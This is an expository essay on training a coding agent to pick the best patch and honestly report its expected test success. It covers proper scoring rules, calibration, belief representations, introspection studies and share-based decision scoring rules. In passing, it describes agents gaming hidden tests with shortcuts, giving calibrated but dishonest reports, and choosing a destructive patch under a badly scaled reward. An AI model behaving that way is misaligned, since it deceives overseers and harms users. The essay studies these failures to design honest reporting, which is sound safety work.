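# Training an Agent to Pursue a Goal and Honestly Report What It Expects

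## The question, the setting and proper scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called the agent is trained with rewards. The agent observes a situation and chooses an action. A program or a person scores the result with a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely in similar situations. Over many rounds, the agent comes to favour actions with a high expected reward. The expectation of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a bet that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expectation of five dollars. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, and now use it to train language models that write and repair software.

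Training an agent by reward shapes what it does but does not show developers how well it expects its actions to turn out. An agent that chooses well may compute such an estimate internally. One problem in AI safety is whether training can get the agent to reveal this estimate without making it worse at choosing. Statistics and economics study closely related problems.

The agent picks an action a and reports a number q. The goal reward u(a) measures how well the task turned out, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from a. The aim is to train one agent that both picks the action with the highest Q(a) and reports q = Q(a). A report is honest if it equals Q(a) and truthful if it matches the facts. For example, an agent that expects 0.9 when the facts support only 0.5 is honest but not truthful if it reports 0.9.

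### Where the question comes from

The problem took this form in a comment under *True answers from AI*, a post by Stuart Armstrong on a forum for AI safety research. Armstrong worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the post is one of a long series of proposals for controlling AI. He had started an index of them in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015), which began with the standard objections to any such proposal, including that an AI can manipulate people. His working rule there was that a designer who wants some property has to define it and program it in, and should not assume that it will follow from something else.

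In the post, the property is honesty and the machine is a kind of Oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe an Oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. They doubt this restriction is enough, since most Oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. Armstrong's version is kept in a box, cut off from the world except for one output channel, on which it emits a single number q. He defines a reward that is highest, on average, when q equals the AI's own expectation of u. The AI gets this reward only when a random process has erased the message before any human could read it. It gets no reward when people do read the number, so it gains nothing by using the number to influence them.

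A commenter replied that most of this was familiar. Developers already train prediction systems by minimising the error between the output and the eventual outcome, which is usually called supervised learning. On this reading, Armstrong's addition was to hide the output while collecting training data in cases where the output might influence the thing it predicts. The commenter added that the method reveals the beliefs only of a learner whose training rewards prediction. The commenter found it more interesting to ask whether we can train a learner to do some other task and also to reveal useful information about its internal state. An example would be an agent that picks a to maximise u(a) and honestly reports its expectation of u(a).

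The distinction is easy to miss because a good forecast looks the same whoever makes it. Suppose a company wants to know what its coding agent expects of each patch, and trains a separate forecaster on past patches and their test results. The forecaster may become accurate and report honestly. But if the agent has worked out that its latest patch fails on leap years and the forecaster has not, the forecaster will give the patch a high probability of success even though the agent expects trouble.

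Armstrong tentatively suggested to the commenter that the AI pursue the goal and the reporting reward together, with the reporting reward attached to one particular future message. He thought such an AI would act roughly like one that pursued the goal alone, except that the reporting reward would give it an extra reason to find things out about u. The two then disagreed over whether ordinary squared error could serve as the reporting reward, which depends on what happens once the AI can influence u as well as predict it.

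### A coding agent that forecasts its own patch

Take an agent whose task is to fix a bug. It submits a patch, a set of changes to a program's code, and the developers then run a set of hidden tests, small programs that check the code and that the agent could not see while it worked. The goal reward u is the share of hidden tests that the patch passes. The agent has two candidates. Patch A is an ambitious rewrite: with probability 0.7 it passes every test, and otherwise it passes none. Patch C is a cautious repair that always passes 60% of the tests. The expectations are

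Q(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and Q(C) = 0.6,

so an agent that maximises u submits patch A. It also reports q, and an honest q for patch A is 0.7.

The overseer, meaning the person or team who decides what to do with the patch, can use q to choose where to spend review time. A patch with a report of 0.98 may need a glance, while one with 0.4 may need an hour or a fresh attempt. When the tests are slow or expensive, or the real test is six months of use by customers, a forecast is all the overseer has on the day of the decision. The agent's own forecast is especially useful because the agent may know things about the patch that no reader of the code would notice. If it wrote a shortcut that satisfies the visible tests and does little else, it may expect to fail the hidden ones, and an honest q would expose the shortcut.

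The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives a practical argument and a safety argument for wanting access to a model's true beliefs. The practical argument is that people can do little with an answer if the model is unreliable and they cannot tell why it gave that answer. The safety argument is that many of the worst cases researchers worry about involve a system that deceives people on purpose, so the more reliably people can draw out a model's true beliefs, the less room it has to deceive them.

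Even a perfectly honest q has limits. Patch A either works completely or fails completely, but a patch that always passed 70% of the tests would earn the same report of 0.7. An overseer who could accept a partial fix but not a total failure would want to know the difference. Also, q concerns only u, whatever u measures. If the agent had found a copy of the hidden tests and written code that recognised them, its honest report would be close to 1.

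### Why squared error draws out the expectation

Asking the agent for an honest number achieves nothing by itself, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. The overseer therefore has to score the report, and can base the score only on what it can see, which is q and the eventual u. A formula for this score is called a proper scoring rule if the agent gets the highest expected score by reporting its real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Wu (2025), a doctoral thesis on scoring rules and the trustworthiness of AI, credits the idea to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

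Squared error is the standard example. The overseer charges the agent a penalty of (q − u)². For a fixed patch, the agent expects to pay

E[(q − u)²] = q² − 2qQ + E[u²],

where E stands for expectation and Q is the expectation of u. The last term does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to q is 2q − 2Q, which is zero only at q = Q, and the second derivative is 2, which is positive, so the point is a minimum. The agent pays least, on average, when it reports exactly what it expects. The same expression rearranges to

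E[(q − u)²] = (q − Q)² + Var(u),

where Var(u), the variance, measures how widely the outcome scatters around its expectation. The first term is the price of misreporting. The second is what remains even for an honest agent.

A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome, |q − u|, can make misreporting the agent's best choice, though it is probably the penalty most people would first think fair. In patch A, the expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so the agent does best by reporting 1 even though it expects 0.7.

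| Report q for patch A | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Reporting the median, the value with half the probability on either side, minimizes expected absolute error. If the report q rises slightly, the penalty grows by that amount for outcomes below q and shrinks by the same amount for outcomes above it, so the expected penalty is lowest when the probabilities on the two sides are equal. Under squared error, the change also depends on how far the outcome is from q, and the best report is the average. Patch C has only one possible outcome, so its median and average are the same and both penalties lead to a report of 0.6.

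This would mislead an overseer who compared reports. If patch A were a little worse, so that it passed everything with probability 0.55, its expectation would be below patch C's. Under absolute error the agent would still report 1 for A and 0.6 for C, so the overseer would prefer the worse patch.

Squared error is one of many strictly proper rules. Armstrong mentions a logarithmic alternative, with score u × log(q) + (1 − u) × log(1 − q). Its expected value has derivative Q/q − (1 − Q)/(1 − q), which is again zero at q = Q. The logarithmic rule penalizes bad mistakes more heavily. An agent that reports 1 and then fails every test receives an infinite penalty, compared with a penalty of 1 under squared error. Armstrong chose a rule related to squared error because the algebra is easier.

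The same method works for yes-or-no events. Let u be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expectation of u is then the probability of the event, so the best report is that probability. For a conditional expectation, Armstrong applies the score only when the condition holds. For example, an agent scored only when the hidden tests include one on leap years would report how well it expects the patch to do given such a test.

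Squared error also penalises small misreports only lightly. The penalty for misreporting by 0.1 is 0.1², or 0.01, so a small competing incentive can distort the report. Suppose reviewers favour patches with confident reports, which adds 0.2q to the agent's reward. The agent now maximises 0.2q − (q − Q)², and its best report is Q + 0.1. For patch A, it would report 0.8 instead of 0.7. The theorem still holds for the scoring rule, but the agent's total reward is no longer a proper scoring rule.

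The case for honest reporting depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the report does not affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states the standard result, taken from a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery, that under a strictly proper rule honesty is the only best response so long as the forecast does not affect what it forecasts. A reviewer who reads q = 0.3 and rewrites the patch breaks this condition. The second is that the patch is already fixed when the agent reports. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21 for patch A and zero for patch C, because C has no variance. This difference can be ignored when scoring a forecaster on other people's patches, but it may influence an agent that chooses the patch itself.

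Economists and computer scientists have studied the second difficulty in human experts. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash start from the fact that proper scoring rules lead a single forecaster to reveal true beliefs about an event such as an election, then consider forecasts conditional on a decision. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, is closest to the commenter's question. In their setting, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The client follows the recommendation, then pays the expert based on the prediction and what happened. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for payments under which the expert does best by recommending the action that is best for the client and forecasting its outcome honestly. The coding agent is in the expert's position, with reward in place of money.

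### Calibration

An overseer cannot look up Q to check a report against it, so the usual substitute is to check calibration. An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. For a graded reward such as u, this means, for example, that patches with a report of 0.7 pass about 70% of their tests on average. Wu lists calibration among the elements of trustworthiness that research has found AI systems to lack.

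Training on squared error tends to produce calibrated reports, even if the agent does not reason about its score. After each result, the training algorithm moves the report q towards the observed result u by a step proportional to the distance between them. On tasks like patch A, which succeed 70% of the time, a success raises q in proportion to 1 − q and a failure lowers it in proportion to q. These changes cancel on average when 0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which gives q = 0.7. If the agent cannot distinguish two kinds of task, its report settles at the average result over both.

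Calibration is a weaker property than honesty, though, and an agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent that overrates its work can report a 0.9 chance of passing in good faith but pass only 70% of the time, which makes it honest but badly calibrated.

The reverse case, in which an agent is calibrated but not honest, should worry an overseer more. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.5 chance. The agent can tell them apart but reports 0.7 on all of them. It succeeds 70% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated even though none of its reports are honest. Its expected squared error is 0.21 per task, compared with 0.17 for honest reports. But an overseer who sees only the reports and the test results can't tell that the agent could have achieved 0.17.

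## What counts as an agent's belief and an honest report of it

An agent that reports a 0.7 chance of success on every task is dishonest only if it believes otherwise, for example that its chance is 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.5 on the hard ones. We can stipulate such beliefs in a hypothetical example, but for a trained neural network we have to explain what it means to have them.

### Honesty and truthfulness

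Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define both terms by describing the same situation twice. They draw causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. The true model records how the world works, and the subjective model records how the agent takes it to work. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y. A truthful answer is the actual value of Y. An honest answer is the agent's best guess, meaning a value y such that

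P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where o is what the agent observes and P is probability according to the subjective model. The agent as a whole counts as honest only if it answers this way under every change to its environment, including changes that never came up in training. Friedl and colleagues assume that the two models contain the same variables and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes directly. They therefore set aside agents whose concepts differ from those of their developers.

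Their example is a football referee who must decide whether a player was offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their wrong calls, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they were bribed, so he overrules a correct call and is also honest but not truthful. The first referee erred because he lacked information. The second had all the information he needed but erred because his model of the world was faulty.

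A best guess can differ from an expectation. For patch A, the most probable value of u is 1 but its expectation is 0.7, so an agent that says "it will pass everything" is honest under the definition above. Friedl and colleagues note that a question can be read, among other things, as a request for a probability or an expected value, and that the definition would have to change to fit. They chose best guesses because language models mostly assert facts in conversation. For the report q, the standard is still q = Q(a), with the expectation taken under the subjective model.

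Honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and observe enough. A theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that as an agent gets closer to choosing the best policy under every shift in its environment, its subjective model must get closer to the true one. If the agent's observations determine the value of Y, the true model gives the correct value probability 1. Once the subjective model is close enough to the true one, it gives that value a probability above one half. The agent's best guess is then always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

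The conditions exclude many of the questions an overseer would want to ask a coding agent. The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect anything that influences its reward, but a patch changes the program and therefore the test results. The theorem also requires that the agent have evidence that settles the question, but an overseer most needs a probability when the evidence doesn't settle it. If nothing the agent can see reveals whether patch A will work, its honest best guess is wrong 30% of the time, however capable it is.

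Truthfulness can still serve as a training target. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. He does best by making the call he thinks is most likely correct, even if his view of the linesmen is mistaken. Squared error elicits an expectation for the same reason, and both methods require someone who can check the answer. The paper's main theorem concerns checkers that can be wrong.

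All of this takes the subjective model as given. Friedl and colleagues say they want to use "belief" in its everyday sense without committing to a theory of machine minds. A developer with an actual network still has to decide which number in it, if any, counts as the agent's expectation.

### Three meanings of "the agent's expectation"

An agent's "belief" could mean a working estimate, a number that the agent computes and uses to choose. For example, an agent might score each candidate patch and submit the one with the highest score. The term could also mean a decoded quantity, which developers extract from the agent's activations, the values a neural network computes as it processes an input. They usually use a probe, a small separate program that takes activations and outputs a prediction. A third possible meaning is an implied probability, the number an observer must attribute to the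 agent to explain its choices. If the agent prefers patch A to a repair that certainly passes 60% of the tests, it acts as if Q(A) is at least 0.6. If it then turns down patch A for a repair that certainly passes 75%, the implied value lies between 0.6 and 0.75.

In a simple agent that compares expectations, all of these agree. They separate in harder cases.

Training by reward can produce an agent that never estimates its chance of success. It might repair old code cautiously and rewrite new code boldly only because those habits earned more reward. Such an agent uses no estimate that a report could match. If long functions tend to fail and the network represents length for some other purpose, a probe could still use that to forecast failure fairly well, even though the forecast plays no part in the agent's choices.

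The policy still makes choices, so it still has an implied probability, but that probability depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that any behaviour looks rational if preferences may vary freely with the details of each case, because the observer can suppose that the agent values whatever it does. They therefore let preferences depend only on the action and the outcome, so that choices can contradict a claim about beliefs. If developers trained this habit-driven agent to report q under squared error, it would learn to give calibrated numbers, but the training would have created the forecast rather than revealed an earlier expectation.

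A well-calibrated forecast from a different system need not be the agent's belief. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A general predictor from the same work had an error of at most about 0.02 on a standard measure of calibration when it forecast whether two other models' answers were correct. An overseer might find such a forecast useful, but it is neither Llama's working estimate nor its implied probability, since Llama would answer the same way without the predictor. It is harder to say how a decoded quantity differs from such a forecast, because a probe is also a separate system. Developers usually train probes on labelled examples and, as Yamin and colleagues note, the labels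 bring in outside information. A probe may learn to recognise failures from activations that the agent does not use.

In the third case, from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a model gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one point otherwise, its expected gain at 60% is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, and it breaks even at a probability of one third. Taken at face value, the refusal implies a probability below one third. But the model might believe 60% and dislike risk, or it might handle wagers badly. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), which had models stake play money on their predictions, Qwen 3 Max Thinking mostly sized its bets according to its advantage. Yet in the opening round of one run it staked the minimum on every question, so anyone who saw only that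 round would have concluded that it was unsure of everything.

The commenter who posed the problem wanted a learner to reveal something about its internal state, which suggests that the working estimate should count as the agent's belief. The implied probability and the decoded quantity are best treated as evidence about that estimate. An implied probability is stronger evidence when it is inferred from more choices, and a decoded quantity needs a test of whether the agent uses it.

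### Conditions for calling an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose such a test as one of four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look inside the model because the usual ways of learning what a person believes, bets and payments under a scoring rule, seem useless on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not want it. That objection is reasonable when a prompt merely promises a payment. In training, however, the score changes the model's parameters whether or not the model wants anything, so a scoring rule can shape the report, though the resulting report may or may not match a belief.

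Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But many other properties coincide with truth on any test set whose answers people already know, such as being easy to verify online or matching what most Westerners think. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

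Accuracy also looks like the wrong standard for honesty, because honesty matters most when the agent is mistaken. An agent that sincerely gives a patch a 0.9 chance of working has a belief even if the patch will fail. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that researchers should establish a decoder on easy questions and then apply it to beliefs that may be false. They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, but judged reasonableness too hard to test.

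Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. A claim and its negation should receive probabilities that sum to 1, and rephrasing a claim should not change its probability. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. The probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should sum to 1, even if nobody knows which it is. But too many properties besides truth pass this test. For example, "most Westerners believe it" can be about as coherent as "it is true".

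Requiring coherence may also exclude real beliefs. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of bets that make money from a model's contradictory forecasts whatever happens. With 14 questions on each of 100 stock-days, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts allowed an average profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked, and at least 1% in six cases. Rounding could account for only a small fraction of this. This incoherence hardly shows that the model lacked beliefs. Yamin and colleagues argue that someone can truthfully report beliefs that break the laws of probability, as people often do.

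Under uniformity, one decoding method should work across subjects, which would let developers extract beliefs about questions whose answers nobody knows. The evidence is somewhat against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. A critic could also say that uniformity serves the researcher's convenience, since an agent that estimates success one way for database code and another way for interface code still has estimates. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the condition is pragmatic and expect better tools to make it easier to meet.

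The remaining condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief when it produces its output. Researchers test this by altering the representation and watching the behaviour. The results are generally hard to interpret, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for informing. The test is easier to interpret with the coding agent, because developers know which choice the estimate should determine. If they edit the activations so that the decoded value for patch A falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent should switch to patch C, which is valued at 0.6. If it still submits patch A, the decoded value does not determine the choice.

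Some philosophers would reject this approach because they think a belief consists in how a system tends to behave and needs no single internal representation, a view called dispositionalism. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people attribute beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head. They looked inside language models largely because behavioural evidence was thin in 2024, but that evidence has since become much richer.

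### Stated probabilities and behaviour

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each, repeated five times, and tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the patient, adding the decision to that probability should not improve a forecast of the true diagnosis. If it does improve the forecast, the stated probability seems to omit some of that information.

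In all 16 pairings of model and task, the decision carried information that the stated probability did not. To measure how much, the researchers trained a predictor of the true diagnosis on the stated probability alone, then on both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The reduction for DeepSeek was also about 5%, but the uncertainty range included zero.

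They also tested whether choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 pairings. In six others, the evidence was consistent with stretches where the choices stayed flat, and in one, Llama on childhood fever, the choices did not move in a consistent direction.

Yamin and colleagues prove that data pass both tests if and only if some roughly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and behave as observed. Passing is therefore weak evidence of honesty. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose.

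Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single hidden number could explain everything a model says and does about a case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for a probability in some form, and the others asked for decisions, including bets and choices with stated penalties for errors. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

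For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, the answer to a single plain request for a probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended on the wording. Many needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. That effect largely disappeared in the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra. Refusing the bet at 2:1 therefore looks more like a defect of weaker models than a permanent feature of the technology, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no events.

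For two of the models, the researchers also generated several passages of reasoning about the same case and drew several probabilities after each one. About half of the variation within a case came from which passage preceded the answer, so two runs of the same model can arrive at different beliefs. A developer who wants the coding agent's expectation should therefore ask in the run that wrote the patch. This also complicates the results of Yamin and colleagues. Their separate conversations kept the report from influencing the decision, but a decision from a second run reflects a second, partly independent judgement of the patient, which could add information to the report even if both runs were honest.

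An agent's report can match its behaviour without matching other signals inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and researchers can treat the probability of its answer as a measure of confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this measure with the confidence models stated in words. Stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. After calibration, the word probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. The pattern held in four models without extended reasoning and four with it.

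Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of how ready the model is to commit. The coding agent's q would then accurately reflect whatever leads it to submit a patch, but would be a poor estimate of how many tests the patch will pass. In small models, the stated figure may carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The same paper describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found perpendicular directions in a model's activations for calibration and for stated confidence. A network can evidently contain information about its own reliability that is missing from its report.

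### Self-reports and outside predictors

A report can match a belief without coming from it. An agent might infer from the bug description what a system like itself would expect, as an outsider could, and report a number that matches its belief. That report is honest by the definition above. But on the leap-year patch, the agent has noticed something that no outsider has, so the inference fails. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that others do not have.

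*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes access to internal states from knowledge of facts about oneself. For example, anyone with the agent's records could state that it passes about 70% of tests on tasks like this. An honest q needs to capture an internal state, such as the agent's expectation that this patch will fail.

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder and colleagues. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models differ in many ways, so the first may predict better for reasons unrelated to introspection. That paper took models without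 any special training and compared their judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

Apparent successes can also come from cues in the visible text. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly state its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work showed that the answer depends on the sentence's style. If the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high temperature whatever the actual setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, that a model must judge its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

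*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied similar controls to two other kinds of experiment. In one, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations, including a measure of whether remembered facts or contradictory statements in the prompt had more influence. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any processing. With Llama 3 70B's representations, the classifier scored 50% and 55% on two versions of the task, while the model itself scored 46% and 54%. With Gemma 3 27B's, it scored 57% and 50%, while the model scored 48% and 42%. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their activations.

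In the other kind of experiment, Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in several openly available models and added trials in which the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported tampering with their activations in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the prompt" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish it from tampering with activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They do not claim that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models the distinction.

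In one controlled experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly generated amounts, which an outsider could not guess from the question. The models then reported those weights accurately. They may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves, though, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether a model can report an estimate it has just formed about one patch.

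Predicting whether Llama's answers are correct is a different skill from honestly reporting Llama's beliefs, so Qwen's success at the first is not evidence against honest self-reports. Suppose Llama assigns 90% probability to a wrong answer and Qwen has the right one. Asked for the probability that Llama's answer is correct, an honest Llama reports 0.9 and Qwen predicts 0.1. Qwen's prediction is more accurate, even though Llama has reported its belief exactly. To test honesty, an outside model would have to predict what Llama will do, such as which bets it will accept. Binder and colleagues came closer to this by asking models to predict behaviour, which their models needed training to do well.

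## When one reward can produce both the best action and an honest report

Suppose the coding agent computes an expectation Q(a) for each patch it could submit. The developer needs a reward under which the agent earns most by submitting the patch with the highest Q(a) and reporting that number. Penalizing squared error alone isn't enough, because an agent that chooses its own patch can reduce its expected error by choosing one whose result is easy to predict. Adding a reward for success can solve this, but only if the two parts have the right form and relative size.

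### The reward from the forum post

In *True answers from AI*, Armstrong uses the reward 2qu − q², which the AI receives only when its message is erased. Leave the erasure aside and give the same reward to the coding agent. For a patch a, it expects to earn

E[2qu − q²] = 2qQ(a) − q² = Q(a)² − (q − Q(a))².

The last term is zero if q = Q(a) and lowers the agent's reward otherwise, so an honest report is best and earns Q(a)². As long as no expectation is negative, the patch with the highest Q(a) also has the highest Q(a)². The agent therefore does best by submitting that patch and honestly reporting how well it expects the patch to do.

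Ordinary squared error, written as a reward, expands to

−(q − u)² = 2qu − q² − u².

The only difference is the final u², which an agent can ignore if it only forecasts finished patches. But an agent that picks the patch can change u². Under this reward, an honest agent earns −Var(u) on average, so it does best by picking the most predictable patch, even if that patch is bad.

The table includes the two earlier candidates and a blank patch, which fails every hidden test. The patch figures here and below are original calculations, not results from the cited papers.

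| Patch | Expected u | Honest agent's reward under 2qu − q² | Honest agent's reward under −(q − u)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% chance of passing everything) | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| C (always passes 60%) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Blank (always fails) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 2qu − q², the agent submits patch A. With squared error, it prefers patch C to patch A, and is indifferent between patch C and the blank patch with a report of 0.

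This explains the disagreement in the comments. A commenter asked why the reward could not be −(q − u)². Armstrong replied that it works "by coincidence", because the only term that is not linear in u is one that a boxed AI cannot affect. He wanted u to appear only to the first power, so that the expected reward would depend on the outcome through Q alone. Penalizing the fourth power of the error, for example, can reward the AI for reporting something other than the expectation. In Armstrong's example, u is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its expectation is 0, but the AI's best report is about 0.33. For patch A, the best report under the fourth power is about 0.57 instead of 0.7. The commenter was right that squared error works for a system that only forecasts, but Armstrong's objection holds once the system also chooses actions.

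Armstrong's own design already had the AI make a choice. In one version, a random process emits a string of bits, and the AI names a string y and gives its expectation of a quantity that equals u if y comes up and 0 if it doesn't. Under the reward 2qu − q², the AI names the string for which this expectation is highest. Under squared error, it could name a string that never comes up and forecast 0, which would be perfectly accurate but useless.

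The condition that expectations must not be negative is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the developer scores patches from −1 to 1, with −1 for a patch that wipes the customer's database. A patch with an expectation of −0.8 then earns (−0.8)² = 0.64, more than the 0.49 for patch A. The agent would do best to submit the destructive patch and honestly report an expectation of −0.8. Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 removes the problem. The destructive patch then has an expectation of 0.1 and earns 0.01, while a patch with an expectation of 0.7 on the old scale earns about 0.72.

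### Selling the agent shares in its project

Economists and computer scientists arrived by a different route at the family of rewards that includes Armstrong's formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first studying such rewards, for projects with only two possible outcomes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, showed that a client can get a single expert to recommend the action the client most prefers, for a broad class of preferences that includes maximising an expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer then worked out the general form of all suitable rewards for a client who maximises an expected value.

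The client never learns what the other options would have produced, so it can base the payment only on the forecast and the result of the chosen action. The overseer of a coding agent is in the same position, because the hidden tests run only on the patch the agent submits.

When the client has no private information of its own, the general form is

s(q, u) = f(q)(u − q) + ∫₀^q f(z) dz,

where f is a function that is never negative and never decreases. Adding a constant changes nothing. Apart from edge cases, every reward that gives the expert no reason to recommend a worse action or misstate its expected value has this form, a result that depends on their theorem that such rewards can draw out only the expected value of the goal.

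Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the formula as a sale of shares. Each share pays u when the project ends. The agent starts with f(0) shares and can buy more, including fractions of a share, at a price that rises as it buys. Its report q is the price at which it stops, and f(q) is the number of shares it then holds. If the agent expects a share to pay 0.7, it gains by buying at 0.5 or 0.6 and loses by buying at 0.8, so it stops at 0.7 and thus reports what it expects. Because it holds shares, it also wants the project to succeed. The price schedule must be the same for every patch, or the agent might choose a patch because that patch's shares are cheaper.

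Setting f(z) = 2z gives

s(q, u) = 2q(u − q) + q² = 2qu − q²,

which is Armstrong's reward. The agent starts with no shares, and the price after it has bought n of them is n/2. With patch A, it buys 1.4 shares for a total of 0.49 and expects them to pay 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, a profit of 0.49. If it exaggerated and reported 0.9, it would buy 1.8 shares for 0.81, expect 1.26 back and make only 0.45. It would have bought the last 0.4 shares at prices above what it thought they were worth.

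The same reasoning works for any suitable f. An agent with expectation Q that reports honestly earns the integral of f from 0 to Q. If it reports q instead, it loses

∫_q^Q [f(z) − f(q)] dz,

which cannot be negative when f never decreases, whether q is above or below Q. If f rises throughout, any misreport costs something. The requirement that f is never negative concerns the action, because it ensures that a higher Q never earns less.

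This also has a geometric interpretation, based on a theorem by Frongillo and Kash in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), which Oesterheld and Conitzer build on. An honest agent's expected reward, plotted against Q, forms a curve, which for Armstrong's reward is Q². A report q commits the agent to the straight line that touches the curve at q, and the agent's expected reward is the height of that line at its true expectation. Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so a dishonest report has a lower expected reward than an honest one. For the agent to choose the best action as well, the curve must rise from left to right.

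If f were negative, the agent would hold a negative number of shares, which traders call selling short, and would profit when the project does badly. The database example fails for this reason, since 2z is negative whenever z is. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that a firm that consults several experts without prior knowledge of what they might know must not let any of them profit from the project's failure.

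At the other extreme, f can be constant, as in ordinary reinforcement learning on u. The developer then gives the agent a fixed number of shares and sells no more. The agent has an incentive to choose the best patch, but no incentive to report anything in particular, because its report doesn't affect its reward.

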